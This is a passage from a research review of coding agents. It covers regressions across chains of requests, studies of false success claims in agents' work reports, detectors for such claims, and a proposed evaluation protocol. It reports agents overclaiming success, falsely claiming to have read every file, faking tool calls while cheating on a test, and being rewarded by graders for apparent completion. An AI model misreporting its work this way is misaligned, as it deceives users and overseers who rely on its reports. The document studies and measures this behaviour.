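On 37 chains of related bugs from the ChainSWE benchmark, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but regressions also rose, from 16 to 23. Counts this small depend heavily on individual mistakes. In one case from the SQL library sqlglot, ordinary Claude Code stopped once the tests for the current bug passed and left ten regressions. The StateHarness agent, which had instructions to rerun the tests for every file it had changed, found a broken test, undid its broad changes and made a narrower repair.

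That success came from rerunning old tests as much as from remembering earlier work. In another case, the agent recorded that its compression program had missed a target and then finished without fixing it. The records also lengthened the average refactoring run from 383 seconds to 529. In the bug-fixing experiment, the agent received all the bugs in one request, so the result doesn't show whether StateHarness preserves what a user said several requests ago.

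Zou and colleagues cite a paper closer to that question, *When the Specification Emerges* (March 2026). In it, Yan, Chen and Zhang found that agents implement a specification less faithfully when it emerges gradually. Their remedy, ProjectGuard, keeps a record of the specification as the user reveals it. Their finding seems to conflict with FeatureLoop, where agents completed more tasks when they received the requirements in stages. Both can be right, because FeatureLoop stated each new requirement in full and never replaced an earlier one. An agent that has to assemble a specification from scattered remarks has more chances to miss part of it.

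### What a fresh conversation rules out

Cuadron and Gupta start a new conversation for every request, so the regressions they found can't be explained by an instruction from an earlier request fading or being summarized badly. An agent could still lose track of something within a single request. It might notice the overlap check when it first reads the booking function and neglect it 15 functions later, much as McMillan's agents stopped adding a comment. No one has tested whether this happens to requirements that an agent infers from code. Most failures disappeared when Cuadron and Gupta let the agent run the tests for earlier requests, which suggests that many of the breaks happened simply because the agent didn't have those tests.

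In a fresh conversation, the agent also never sees rules that exist only in old messages. This matters less when the agent can infer the rule from the code. For example, an agent that finds a field called `price_cents` can infer that the project stores money as whole cents. But if a user once said "never send booking details to an outside service", the code contains no such service and doesn't show that anyone ruled one out. An agent that later adds email reminders could break the rule without removing a line or failing a test. A user who starts each request in a fresh conversation therefore needs to put such prohibitions in the policy file, and preferably in an automatic check as well.

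## Whether reports of success match the work

If an agent breaks a requirement without noticing, the user's next chance of finding out is the agent's report on its work. Four 2026 studies of agents' claims about their own work all found many false ones. The studies counted false claims of all kinds, including those about new features, file counts and deployments, and did not separate out those made after an earlier requirement broke. Their figures therefore indicate how reliable reports are in general, but not how often a report fails to mention a regression.

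### How many reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one work report from each where they could. They excluded reports that were out of scope or hard to classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier records, and another verified the results. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing.

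Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One wrong detail is enough for a report to be counted, so this doesn't mean that 37% of the work was bad. In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", although the list loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. The rate is lower for individual claims. The accuracy figures for the researchers' automatic detector imply that 484 of 2,356 claims (21%) were unfaithful.

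The true rate of unfaithful claims in these sessions could be higher, because the count leaves out claims the researchers couldn't settle and claims that fit the records but prove false when someone uses the software. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private company projects.

### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It found 16,118 well-supported episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This figure leaves out false claims that developers didn't notice.

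The share of episodes that involved misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of episodes per user message fell, so misreporting itself may not have become more common. The rise was also not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code-editor sessions separately. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, which could explain part of the rise, because misreporting makes up more of their episodes (26.7%, compared with 20.4% in code-editor sessions).

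Yang and colleagues used 1,221 of these misreporting episodes to build a second sample, separate from the 435 reports. They kept cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it. They were able to classify 339 claims:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported that a plugin should start normally, but had tested it only with a stand-in for the real program |
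| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when the directory listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without ruling out the others |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

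The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims fit two categories. The 69.3% does not apply to the random sample of reports. Developers are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a mistaken explanation, so overstated success is probably more common among the claims they challenge than among false claims in general.

### Real edits, passing tests and a false claim

Many of these agents had done real work. In one case, a developer asked an agent to update an open pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request came from a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name without effect before finding the fork and pushing the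 merge there. The tests were a fair check of the code, but they didn't check whether it had been pushed to the right repository.

In another case, a database table needed the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the program had created, rebuilt or recovered it. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But its code stopped early if the table already had a composite key (a key made of several columns), so it never restored any missing indexes. No test exercised that path, so the agent would have had to trace it in its own code to find the evidence against its claim.

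On average, dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the developer's reading and testing between messages. The figures also don't isolate the extra turns and time caused by the false claim, because much of the activity went into finishing or repairing work that would have been necessary even after an accurate report.

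Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was presumably about the broken software rather than the report.

### Claims to have reviewed everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' claims to have read all the files in a review, which are easy to verify. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a work plan based on 519 documents. The files for each task fit within every model's limit on how much text it can take in, so no agent had to skip any for lack of room. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

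A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools, which is a lenient standard. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files counted as read.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. In only 366 of the 1,140 runs (32.1%) did an agent read something from every file. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent disclosed the gap in 152 (19.6%), didn't mention it in 213 (27.5%) and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%). The results for five of the models, out of 100 runs each, show how much the pattern varies:

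| Model | Read from every file | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

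In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra agents that handle parts of a task for the main one. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports, meaning those with false claims or unmentioned gaps, was 80.7% when subagents were prohibited and 93.8% when they were required. But requiring subagents also led to many more complete reviews, so the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to 30.5%. The share of all runs is more relevant to deciding whether to use subagents.

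In the same experiment, agents that were not allowed to use subagents still falsely claimed a complete review in 60.5% of their incomplete runs. This weakens the explanation that the main agent innocently repeats a subagent's false assurance.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary coding. The researchers made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The agents also reviewed files rather than changing software.

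### Claims that a database contradicts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing claims with the final state of the system they worked on. In tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents handle requests such as refunds and flight changes, and a program checks the database afterward. The agent claimed success in 616 (36%) of 1,730 failed tasks, acknowledged the failure in 753 (44%) and was ambiguous in the rest.

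Agents presented between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. The share was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Such a check may discourage false claims or expose the problem before the agent finishes. But one set of tasks isn't enough to establish this, since telecom support differs from the other two in many ways.

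The overall rate was higher, at 75.8%, on the study's other benchmark, AppWorld, which has tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping. That figure covers models from the time of GPT-4o and leaves out agents that stopped without reporting a status, so it is weak evidence about current coding agents.

### Catching false reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the agent's earlier records and a guide to the common kinds of false claim. It splits the report into claims and looks for evidence for or against each one. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The counts in this table follow from the published rates:

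| Method | Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Simple request | 289 | 78 | 78.8% | 59.7% |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method found. Precision may be lower in practice, because the researchers scored alarms only on claims they had already annotated. Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one, the agent reported that an installation command had created a file, which that command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

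Advani had much less success with language models as judges. The best one scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and giving judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task had succeeded. A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. A reviewer who read the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, though half of what they read would be false alarms. The classifier did worse when moved between airline and retail tasks because it relied on vocabulary specific to each.

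The two studies probably disagree because they used models for different jobs. Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether a whole task had succeeded. FaithDetector uses a much newer model to compare individual statements with a log. Comparing statements with a log is also easier than judging finished code, which Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers did little better than chance.

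A detector of this kind checks only what a report claims. In the booking program, it could flag an unsupported claim about existing bookings, but it could not flag a report that describes recurring bookings accurately and omits that the overlap rule was lost.

### What the model developers report

Companies that build these models now measure false claims too, and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026) describes a test from the Claude Fable 5 system card in which a model summarizes a coding session with failing tests and unimplemented features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

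Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The results probably differ because the session in Anthropic's test contains failures that the model only has to report. In OverclaimBench, no error message marks a file that the agent never opened, so the agent has to compare what it read with what it should have read. A lost requirement is often more like the unopened file, since no visible test fails.

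Newer models have not improved in every respect. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This is different from giving a false report unprompted, and Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, that newer model sometimes stops before finishing a long task and lists what remains. This is inconvenient for the user but an honest report of incomplete work.

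Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding work. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover misaligned behavior in general, so the drop doesn't show that false completion claims halved.

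### Error or dishonesty

To call an agent dishonest, we need at least some reason to think it had evidence against its claim. False claims differ a good deal in this respect:

| What shows the claim is false | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own records | "I read every file," when it never opened some of them | Dishonesty or carelessness |
| A gap between the claim and the agent's checks | "The plugin should start normally," after a test with a stand-in | Overconfidence |
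| Only tests the agent could not see | "Recurring bookings work," when a hidden test fails | Error |

The false claims in OverclaimBench are the strongest evidence for dishonesty, since the agent's own records contradict them, though Smyth and colleagues decline to judge intent. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. If agents were just losing track among hundreds of files, the false claims should come mostly from those that had missed only a few. An agent that claims a complete review after reading less than a tenth of the material is at best not checking whether its claim is true.

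Some of the reports look more like self-deception than concealment. In one follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the step correctly, apparently without noticing the difference, and then certified that it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest that the model recognized a familiar proof and did not verify the one it was given, though they present this only as an interpretation.

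Similarly, Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, in its written reasoning it explained why the action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

Current agents sometimes falsify evidence deliberately. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. However, this setting was far from routine coding.

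Claims that go beyond what an agent checked are weaker evidence of dishonesty than false claims about which checks it ran. In the plugin case, the agent ran a test with a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the real program would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent did run the test, but it drew too broad a conclusion from the result, as people often do. Reporting that it had tested the real program would have been dishonest.

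The 339 classified claims don't fit neatly into these categories. Records the agent had contradict most of the 45 misreported observations. In another 56 claims, the agent was overconfident, treating an intermediate result as proof that something worked. But the largest groups are 110 claims that the work was complete and 71 that the software handled some condition. For many of these, as in the database case, the contrary evidence was in code the agent had written or could have read, and the records don't show whether the agent understood the consequences.

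When only hidden tests show that an agent's claim is false, the claim is evidence only of a mistake, unless the agent also exaggerated how much it had checked. Many of the unnoticed failures in BOBA-Bench seem to be like this. In some, however, the agent had seen output naming a test that was still failing. If it reported success without mentioning that test, its report contradicted its own records.

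Claude Sonnet 4.6 often didn't report failures it had seen, which suggests that its false reports weren't all sincere errors and supports the view that claiming success had become a habit. The two newer Claude models usually did report failures they had seen. But newer models still often made false claims when they had failed to do something and no error drew attention to it. On this evidence, current agents are better described as careless about the truth of their reports than as lying.

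Reading a model's reasoning might settle more cases, since it could show whether the model had identified a claim as false. But this may be getting harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers are less able to detect misbehavior from what it writes.

### What training rewards

Tang and colleagues hypothesize that training rewards correct code and the appearance of completion more reliably than honest reporting, because honesty is harder to measure. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful.

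This could happen in two ways. The Redwood Research post's explanation is that the grader can't tell a finished task from a convincing summary. Alternatively, the grader may never have rewarded a false claim. If training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, it could have learned to report completion without learning to do so only when the work is done. False reports would then appear only later, on tasks tedious enough that the model stops early. Better graders would help in the first case, but the second would also require training on tasks that models often leave unfinished.

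OpenAI tried to correct o3's behavior by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Including runs in which they didn't mention the gap, 93.6% of the incomplete runs were misleading.

This doesn't show that the training failed, because nobody knows how the models would have behaved without it. The training may also have taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they skipped part of a possible one. Establishing the cause would require training the same model with and without a reward for honest reports, which none of the four studies did.

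### Reports after an earlier requirement breaks

None of the four studies links a false claim to a requirement that was met and later broken. Tang and colleagues come closest. In about 1,000 episodes, or 27.56% of those in which an agent misreported its work, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint from the developer. It reported meeting the constraint despite visible evidence that it hadn't. But the developer may have stated the constraint in the same request, and the agent may never have satisfied it, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents make false reports after regressions.

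Results from BOBA-Bench suggest that many reports after a regression are honest mistakes. Often only earlier behavior broke, and the agent could neither remember the earlier requests nor see their tests. A report that the new feature worked would then have been true. A report that "everything works" would have been false, but the agent often had no sign that anything had broken. It is more serious if the agent claimed to have checked the old behavior when it hadn't, or saw an old test fail and left that out of the report.

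## How to measure persistence and honest reporting together

Benchmarks that rerun old tests check whether earlier requirements are still met, and studies of work reports grade what the agent tells the user, but neither measures both. One evaluation could do so using the changed repository and closing message that a run produces. Published benchmarks already contain most of the parts needed to build it.

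### Preparing the requests and tests

The evaluator needs a series of requests, hidden tests for each one, and reference solutions. Ideally, different people write the tests and the solutions from the same description, as in FeatureLoop, so that the tests don't require incidental details of the reference solutions. Shen and colleagues add that a later test in the series may assume that the code passed the earlier tests, but not that its structure matches the reference.

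Before any agent starts, the evaluator replays the reference solutions in order. Let S(*i*) be the reference code after request *i*. The new tests for request *i* must fail on S(*i* − 1) and pass on S(*i*), and S(*i*) must also pass every earlier test still in force. Pan and colleagues certified SWE-Maintain this way. A successful replay proves that at least one program can satisfy the whole series, so a contradiction between requests can't explain an agent's failure. It doesn't prove that the tests accept other correct programs, which Feng and colleagues checked by running some of their tests on alternative correct implementations and on deliberately faulty ones.

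When a later request changes part of an earlier requirement, the evaluator also has to update the old test so that it checks only what still applies. In the booking program, request 5 allows overlapping bookings in shared rooms, so the old overlap test should now book an ordinary room. A test that used a shared room would mark correct behavior as broken. Dropping the test would hide the regression from request 3 and raise the final score from three of five requirements to three of four.

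Unstable tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is correct, do more harm in a long series of requests than in a single task. Suppose a suite has 100 tests, each of which fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, and the evaluator runs the suite after each of 20 requests. A perfect project would show at least one false failure 86% of the time. Each false failure would look like a regression that a later request repaired.

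Pan and colleagues ran their tests repeatedly and discarded tasks with inconsistent results. This removes the tests that fail most erratically, but a test that fails once in 1,000 runs will still pass 20 trial runs in a row 98% of the time. The evaluator should also rerun any test that fails during grading, on both the agent's code and the reference. If it sometimes fails on the reference too, the test is at fault. If it sometimes fails on the agent's code but never on the reference, the agent may have introduced an intermittent bug.

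### Running the agent

For each request, the evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Run the new tests on the agent's current code, to see whether the requested behavior already exists.
2. Give the agent the request and the code that its own earlier work left behind.
3. Save the new code, the record of commands and outputs, and the closing message.
4. Copy the code to a separate environment and run every hidden test still in force.
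5. Issue the next request without revealing the results.
6. As a control, give the same request to the same agent on the reference code.

Step 1 matters because an agent that changes nothing could otherwise get credit for a feature. In the booking program, the test for request 5 would pass before the agent did anything, because the program already accepts every overlap. Pan and colleagues found this problem in only 10 of 647 tasks whose starting code passed all earlier tests, but it could be more common where users reverse earlier decisions.

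The control in step 6 measures how hard each request is when the agent starts from sound code. It's simplest when every request opens a new conversation, because then only the code differs between the two runs. If the agent keeps its conversation between requests, the evaluator has to choose a conversation for the run on the reference code. With an empty one, the runs would differ in both code and conversation, and the agent's own would describe edits that the reference code doesn't contain.

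Both kinds of run need repeating, because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Cuadron and Gupta account for this variation by making eight attempts at each chain. Pan and colleagues make one attempt per condition, which is enough to estimate an average over many tasks but not to judge any single task.

### Stopping at the first failure or continuing

Shen and colleagues end a run at its first failure. They argue that an agent that continues is working on code that already violates a requirement, so a later failure could come from poor maintenance, poor repair or a difficult request. The first failure is easier to interpret because it marks where the agent first failed to maintain its own project. They also considered repairing the code with the reference solution after each failure and letting the agent continue, but rejected this for their main score because the agent would be building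 on work it hadn't done.

The objection to continuing after a failure applies mostly to crude scores. An evaluator that records which tests were already failing before each request can separate new failures from inherited ones, and can use the control run to judge how hard the request was. If a project that still works has a 4.6% chance of failing at each request, about the rate in BOBA-Bench, stopping at the first failure leaves on average a third of the requests in a 20-request series untried.

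The evaluator can also compute the stricter score from a continued run by giving zero credit for everything after the first failure. A run that stopped at the first failure has no later results from which to compute the other score. Continuing uses more tokens, which is a serious concern because Shen and colleagues' multi-round runs consumed about 24.4 billion tokens even with early stopping.

Stopping has another drawback in a continuing conversation. If a new request arrives only after a pass, it confirms that the previous work was correct, information an unsupervised agent wouldn't have.

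Continuing is therefore the better default, with the position of the first failure reported as one result among several.

### Four measures of persistence

Suppose there are *n* requests, and request *i* adds one requirement, numbered *i*. Let *x*(*g*, *i*) be 1 if the code after request *i* passes every hidden test for requirement *g*, and 0 otherwise. Let A(*i*) be the set of requirements in force after request *i*.

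The success rate on the latest request is the usual measure of a coding agent:

latest-request success = (1/*n*) × Σ *x*(*i*, *i*), summed over all requests *i*

The share of active requirements met includes the older ones:

share met after request *i* = (1/|A(*i*)|) × Σ *x*(*g*, *i*), summed over all *g* in A(*i*)

Retention covers only requirements that once worked and faced another check. Let E be the set of requirements that passed after some request and that the evaluator checked again after a later one:

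retention = (requirements in E that never failed a check after first passing) / |E|

Clean completion is the strictest:

clean completion = 1 if *x*(*g*, *i*) = 1 for every request *i* and every *g* in A(*i*), and 0 otherwise

A separate suite should cover whatever the program did before the first request, as in FeatureLoop.

These measures can rank agents differently. In FeatureLoop, GPT-6 Astra completed one more task than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but met a smaller share of the final requirements on average (82.2% versus 86.5%). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each got every stage right on the first response in 66.7% of the runs with usable results, but GPT-6 Astra's retention was 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 85%.

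An agent can also carry out the latest request while failing an older requirement. In FeatureLoop, when a later request contained information the agent couldn't have had before, agents carried out the request on the first response in 717 of 927 cases (77.3%). In 76 of those 717, another requirement was still unmet.

Retention doesn't account for how many later requests could have broken each requirement, so a requirement that survived one later request counts as much as one that survived 15. Dividing the number of breaks by the number of times a working requirement was exposed to another request gives a fairer comparison between short and long projects. Retention should also be reported alongside latest-request success, because an agent that satisfies few requirements has few to break.

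### Scoring the booking program

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest-request success | Requests 1, 2, 3 and 5 pass their own checks; the CSV export fails | 4 of 5 |
| Requirements met at the end | UTC times, recurring bookings and shared rooms work; the overlap rule and the export don't | 3 of 5 |
| Retention | UTC times and recurring bookings survive; the overlap rule doesn't | 2 of 3 |
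| Clean completion | New failures appear at requests 3 and 4 | No |
| "Done" is false about its own request | Request 4 | 1 of 5 |
| "Done" is false if it means that everything works | Requests 3, 4 and 5 | 3 of 5 |

The retention rate includes only three requirements. It excludes the export, which never worked, and shared rooms, which first passed at the last request, because neither could have broken later. An alternative is to count exposures, meaning each later request that could have broken a working requirement. The UTC rule had four exposures, recurring bookings had two, and the overlap rule had one, which broke it. That is one break in seven exposures, or 14%.

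The score of 4 out of 5 for the latest request is generous because it counts request 5, which step 1 of the protocol would flag. A user who tried each new feature would probably still call this agent 80% reliable, even though the software double-books rooms and its export doesn't work.

The last two rows use the same five messages. "Done" usually means that the agent carried out the request, and on that reading only one report is false. But a user who plans to release the program after request 5 may take it to mean that the program works. Evaluators should therefore publish both rates and state which reading each one is based on.

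### Separating a long-sequence effect from compounding

Agents complete fewer long series than short ones, but this would happen even if the length did no harm. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to tell the difference. They first measure how often the agent passes each stage when it starts from a suitable checkpoint, such as the reference code, with all earlier stages complete. If *q*(*i*) is that rate for stage *i*, the expected success rate for the whole series is the product

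P(expected) = *q*(1) × *q*(2) × … × *q*(*n*)

They then run the agent through the whole series and compare:

residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

The residual is zero when ordinary compounding accounts for the result, and positive when the agent does worse over the full series than its separate results predict. In the paper's example, an agent has an 80% chance of making each of four repairs, so it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means it succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted.

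The residual can also show where the shortfall appears. If *r*(*i*) is the success rate at stage *i* among full runs that passed every earlier stage, the residual is the sum of ln(*q*(*i*)/*r*(*i*)) over all stages. A large term at the third repair shows researchers where to start looking, though the problem may have begun earlier.

BOBA-Bench has enough published figures for a rough calculation. The second column of this table gives each model's success rate on single requests from the developers' code, and the third raises it to the twentieth power:

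| Model | Single request | Predicted for 20 | Observed clean completion | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 49% | 55.8% | −0.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 37% | 38.2% | −0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 24% | 38.7% | −0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 33% | 27.5% | +0.18 |

This calculation shows little sign of a long-sequence effect, but it is too crude to rule one out. An error of one percentage point in the single-request rate changes the residual by about 0.2. The single-request rates also leave out many harder projects, which makes the predictions too high.

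Averaging success rates across projects has the opposite effect, making the predicted completion rate too low. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half of the projects and has a 90% chance at each request in the other half. Based on its average success rate of 95%, we would predict that it completes 36% of 20-request series, but it would complete 56%. This could explain why GPT-6 Astra appears to beat its prediction so easily. Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the rates within each project before averaging.

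A residual near zero would also be compatible with BOBA-Bench's main finding that missed mistakes make later requests fail, because the first mistake rules out clean completion whatever happens afterward.

The final state of the code needs a different baseline because agents sometimes repair what they broke. A simple baseline uses the chance that a working project breaks at a request and the chance that a broken one recovers. If these are 4.6% and 2.7%, respectively, 39% of projects would get through 20 requests without a failure and 51% would work at the end, which matches the BOBA-Bench averages. A low repair rate is therefore enough to produce the gap between 39% and 51%, but the match doesn't show that the model is right, since two adjustable numbers can fit two results.

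Precise residuals take many runs. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance:

variance ≈ Σ (1 − *q*(*i*)) / (*m*(*i*) × *q*(*i*)) + (1 − P(observed)) / (*m*(0) × P(observed))

Here *m*(*i*) is the number of trials at stage *i* and *m*(0) is the number of full runs. For 20 requests, each with a 95% success rate, ten trials of each request and ten full runs would give a 95% interval of about ±1.0, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than the estimate by a factor of nearly three. With 100 trials of each request and 100 full runs, the interval shrinks to about ±0.33. Trials that share a project are less informative than the formula assumes, so Peng and colleagues recommend estimating the interval by resampling whole tasks.

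Even a large residual doesn't identify a cause. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs with condensed conversations succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the same tasks with and without condensing.

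The expected rate also depends on the choice of checkpoint, and differs between starting the agent from repaired code, starting it with an empty conversation and telling it the current stage. If reasonable choices produce residuals with opposite signs, Peng and colleagues recommend reporting the range and drawing no conclusion about the sign.

### Scoring the report

An agent's report can be true by luck or false despite a careful check, so the evaluator has to compare it with the agent's records as well as with the hidden tests.

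Yang and colleagues provide a suitable standard, which counts a claim as faithful if the records support its scope, its conditions and the version of the software it describes. In one of their cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, and the new one hadn't started. In another, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line saying how many files it had checked, then announced "All clean". The records showed that the check had run but didn't show whether it had found errors.

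For coding agents, the evaluator could also check the evidence they cite. If an agent cites its own test of the overlap rule, the evaluator can run that test on a copy of the program with the rule removed. If the test still passes, it doesn't support the agent's claim.

The hidden tests then show whether the claim was right. Let *p* be 1 if the report says that a requirement works, 0.5 if it expresses real doubt and 0 if it says that the requirement doesn't work. Let *x* be 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. A standard way of grading forecasts gives

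accuracy = 1 − (*p* − *x*)²

| The report says | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 1 | 0 |
| It may not work | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| It doesn't work | 0 | 1 |

This penalizes needless doubt. An agent that hedges every time scores 0.75 however good its work is, so claiming success pays whenever the agent is right more than three quarters of the time. The evaluator can then subtract a penalty for claims that the records contradict or don't support:

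report score = average accuracy − *k* × (share of claims that are unfaithful)

The choice of *k* is a value judgment about how much worse it is to claim a check that never happened than to make an honest mistake, so evaluators should publish both parts as well as the total.

If each of the booking agent's five reports is treated as a claim about its own request, and the agent had properly checked every feature except the CSV export, its accuracy is 0.8. The false CSV report was also unfaithful, because the agent had tried only an unconnected routine, so the score falls to 0.6 with *k* = 1. If the agent had expressed doubt about only the export, it would have scored 0.95. It would have earned a perfect score by reporting "The export command is not connected yet", even though the feature still didn't work.

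This score would mostly reflect how well an agent codes. Agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of BOBA-Bench requests, so an agent that reported "no new failures" every time would have an accuracy of 0.914 without detecting any of its mistakes. To measure honesty about mistakes, the evaluator has to look separately at the cases where something broke.

### How often agents disclose a regression

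The measure in this subsection is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It asks how often a report discloses a regression, given that one occurred:

disclosure rate = (requests that caused a regression and whose report disclosed it) / (requests that caused a regression)

A report should count as disclosing a regression only if it identifies the affected behavior well enough for the user to find the problem. "Overlapping bookings may no longer be refused" would count, but "Some older features may be affected" would not, because an agent could write that every time. A report can also omit the regression or deny it, for example by stating that existing bookings behave as before. The evaluator should count denials separately from omissions, since a user who reads a denial has less reason to check.

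The disclosure rate needs a companion, because an agent could reach 100% by listing every feature as possibly broken:

false-alarm rate = (requests that caused no regression but whose report warned of one) / (requests that caused no regression)

In the booking example, the agent caused one regression and didn't disclose it, so its disclosure rate is 0 of 1. Its false-alarm rate is 0 of 4.

How much damage reaches the user depends on the number of undisclosed regressions per 100 requests, which neither the regression rate nor the disclosure rate gives on its own. An agent that breaks a requirement in 10 of 100 requests and discloses half of the breaks leaves the user with five undisclosed regressions. An agent that breaks a requirement in 2 of 100 requests and discloses neither break leaves two. Most users would be better off with the second agent, even though it discloses a smaller share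 of its regressions.

The evaluator should also group regressions by what the agent could have known, from cases where it saw a test fail to cases where nothing it read pointed to the problem. A single disclosure rate for all regressions would mostly measure how good the project's visible tests are.

To keep hindsight from biasing the grading, one judge could list a report's warnings without seeing the test results, and another could match them to the regressions. People would have to check a sample of these judgments. When two researchers in Yang and colleagues' study independently classified false claims, their agreement was good but not perfect (0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

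Much of the data may already exist. Cuadron and Gupta have released the records of every evaluated run, and by their tests nearly 1,400 of the first-attempt failures included a regression. Someone could check whether the agents' reports disclosed these regressions, although some agents may have left only a short message because they hand in their work with a submit command. FeatureLoop's log has 104 regressions. If 20% of them were disclosed, the estimated range for the overall disclosure rate would be about 12% to 28% at best. GPT-6 Astra caused only two of the regressions, too few to estimate a separate rate for it.

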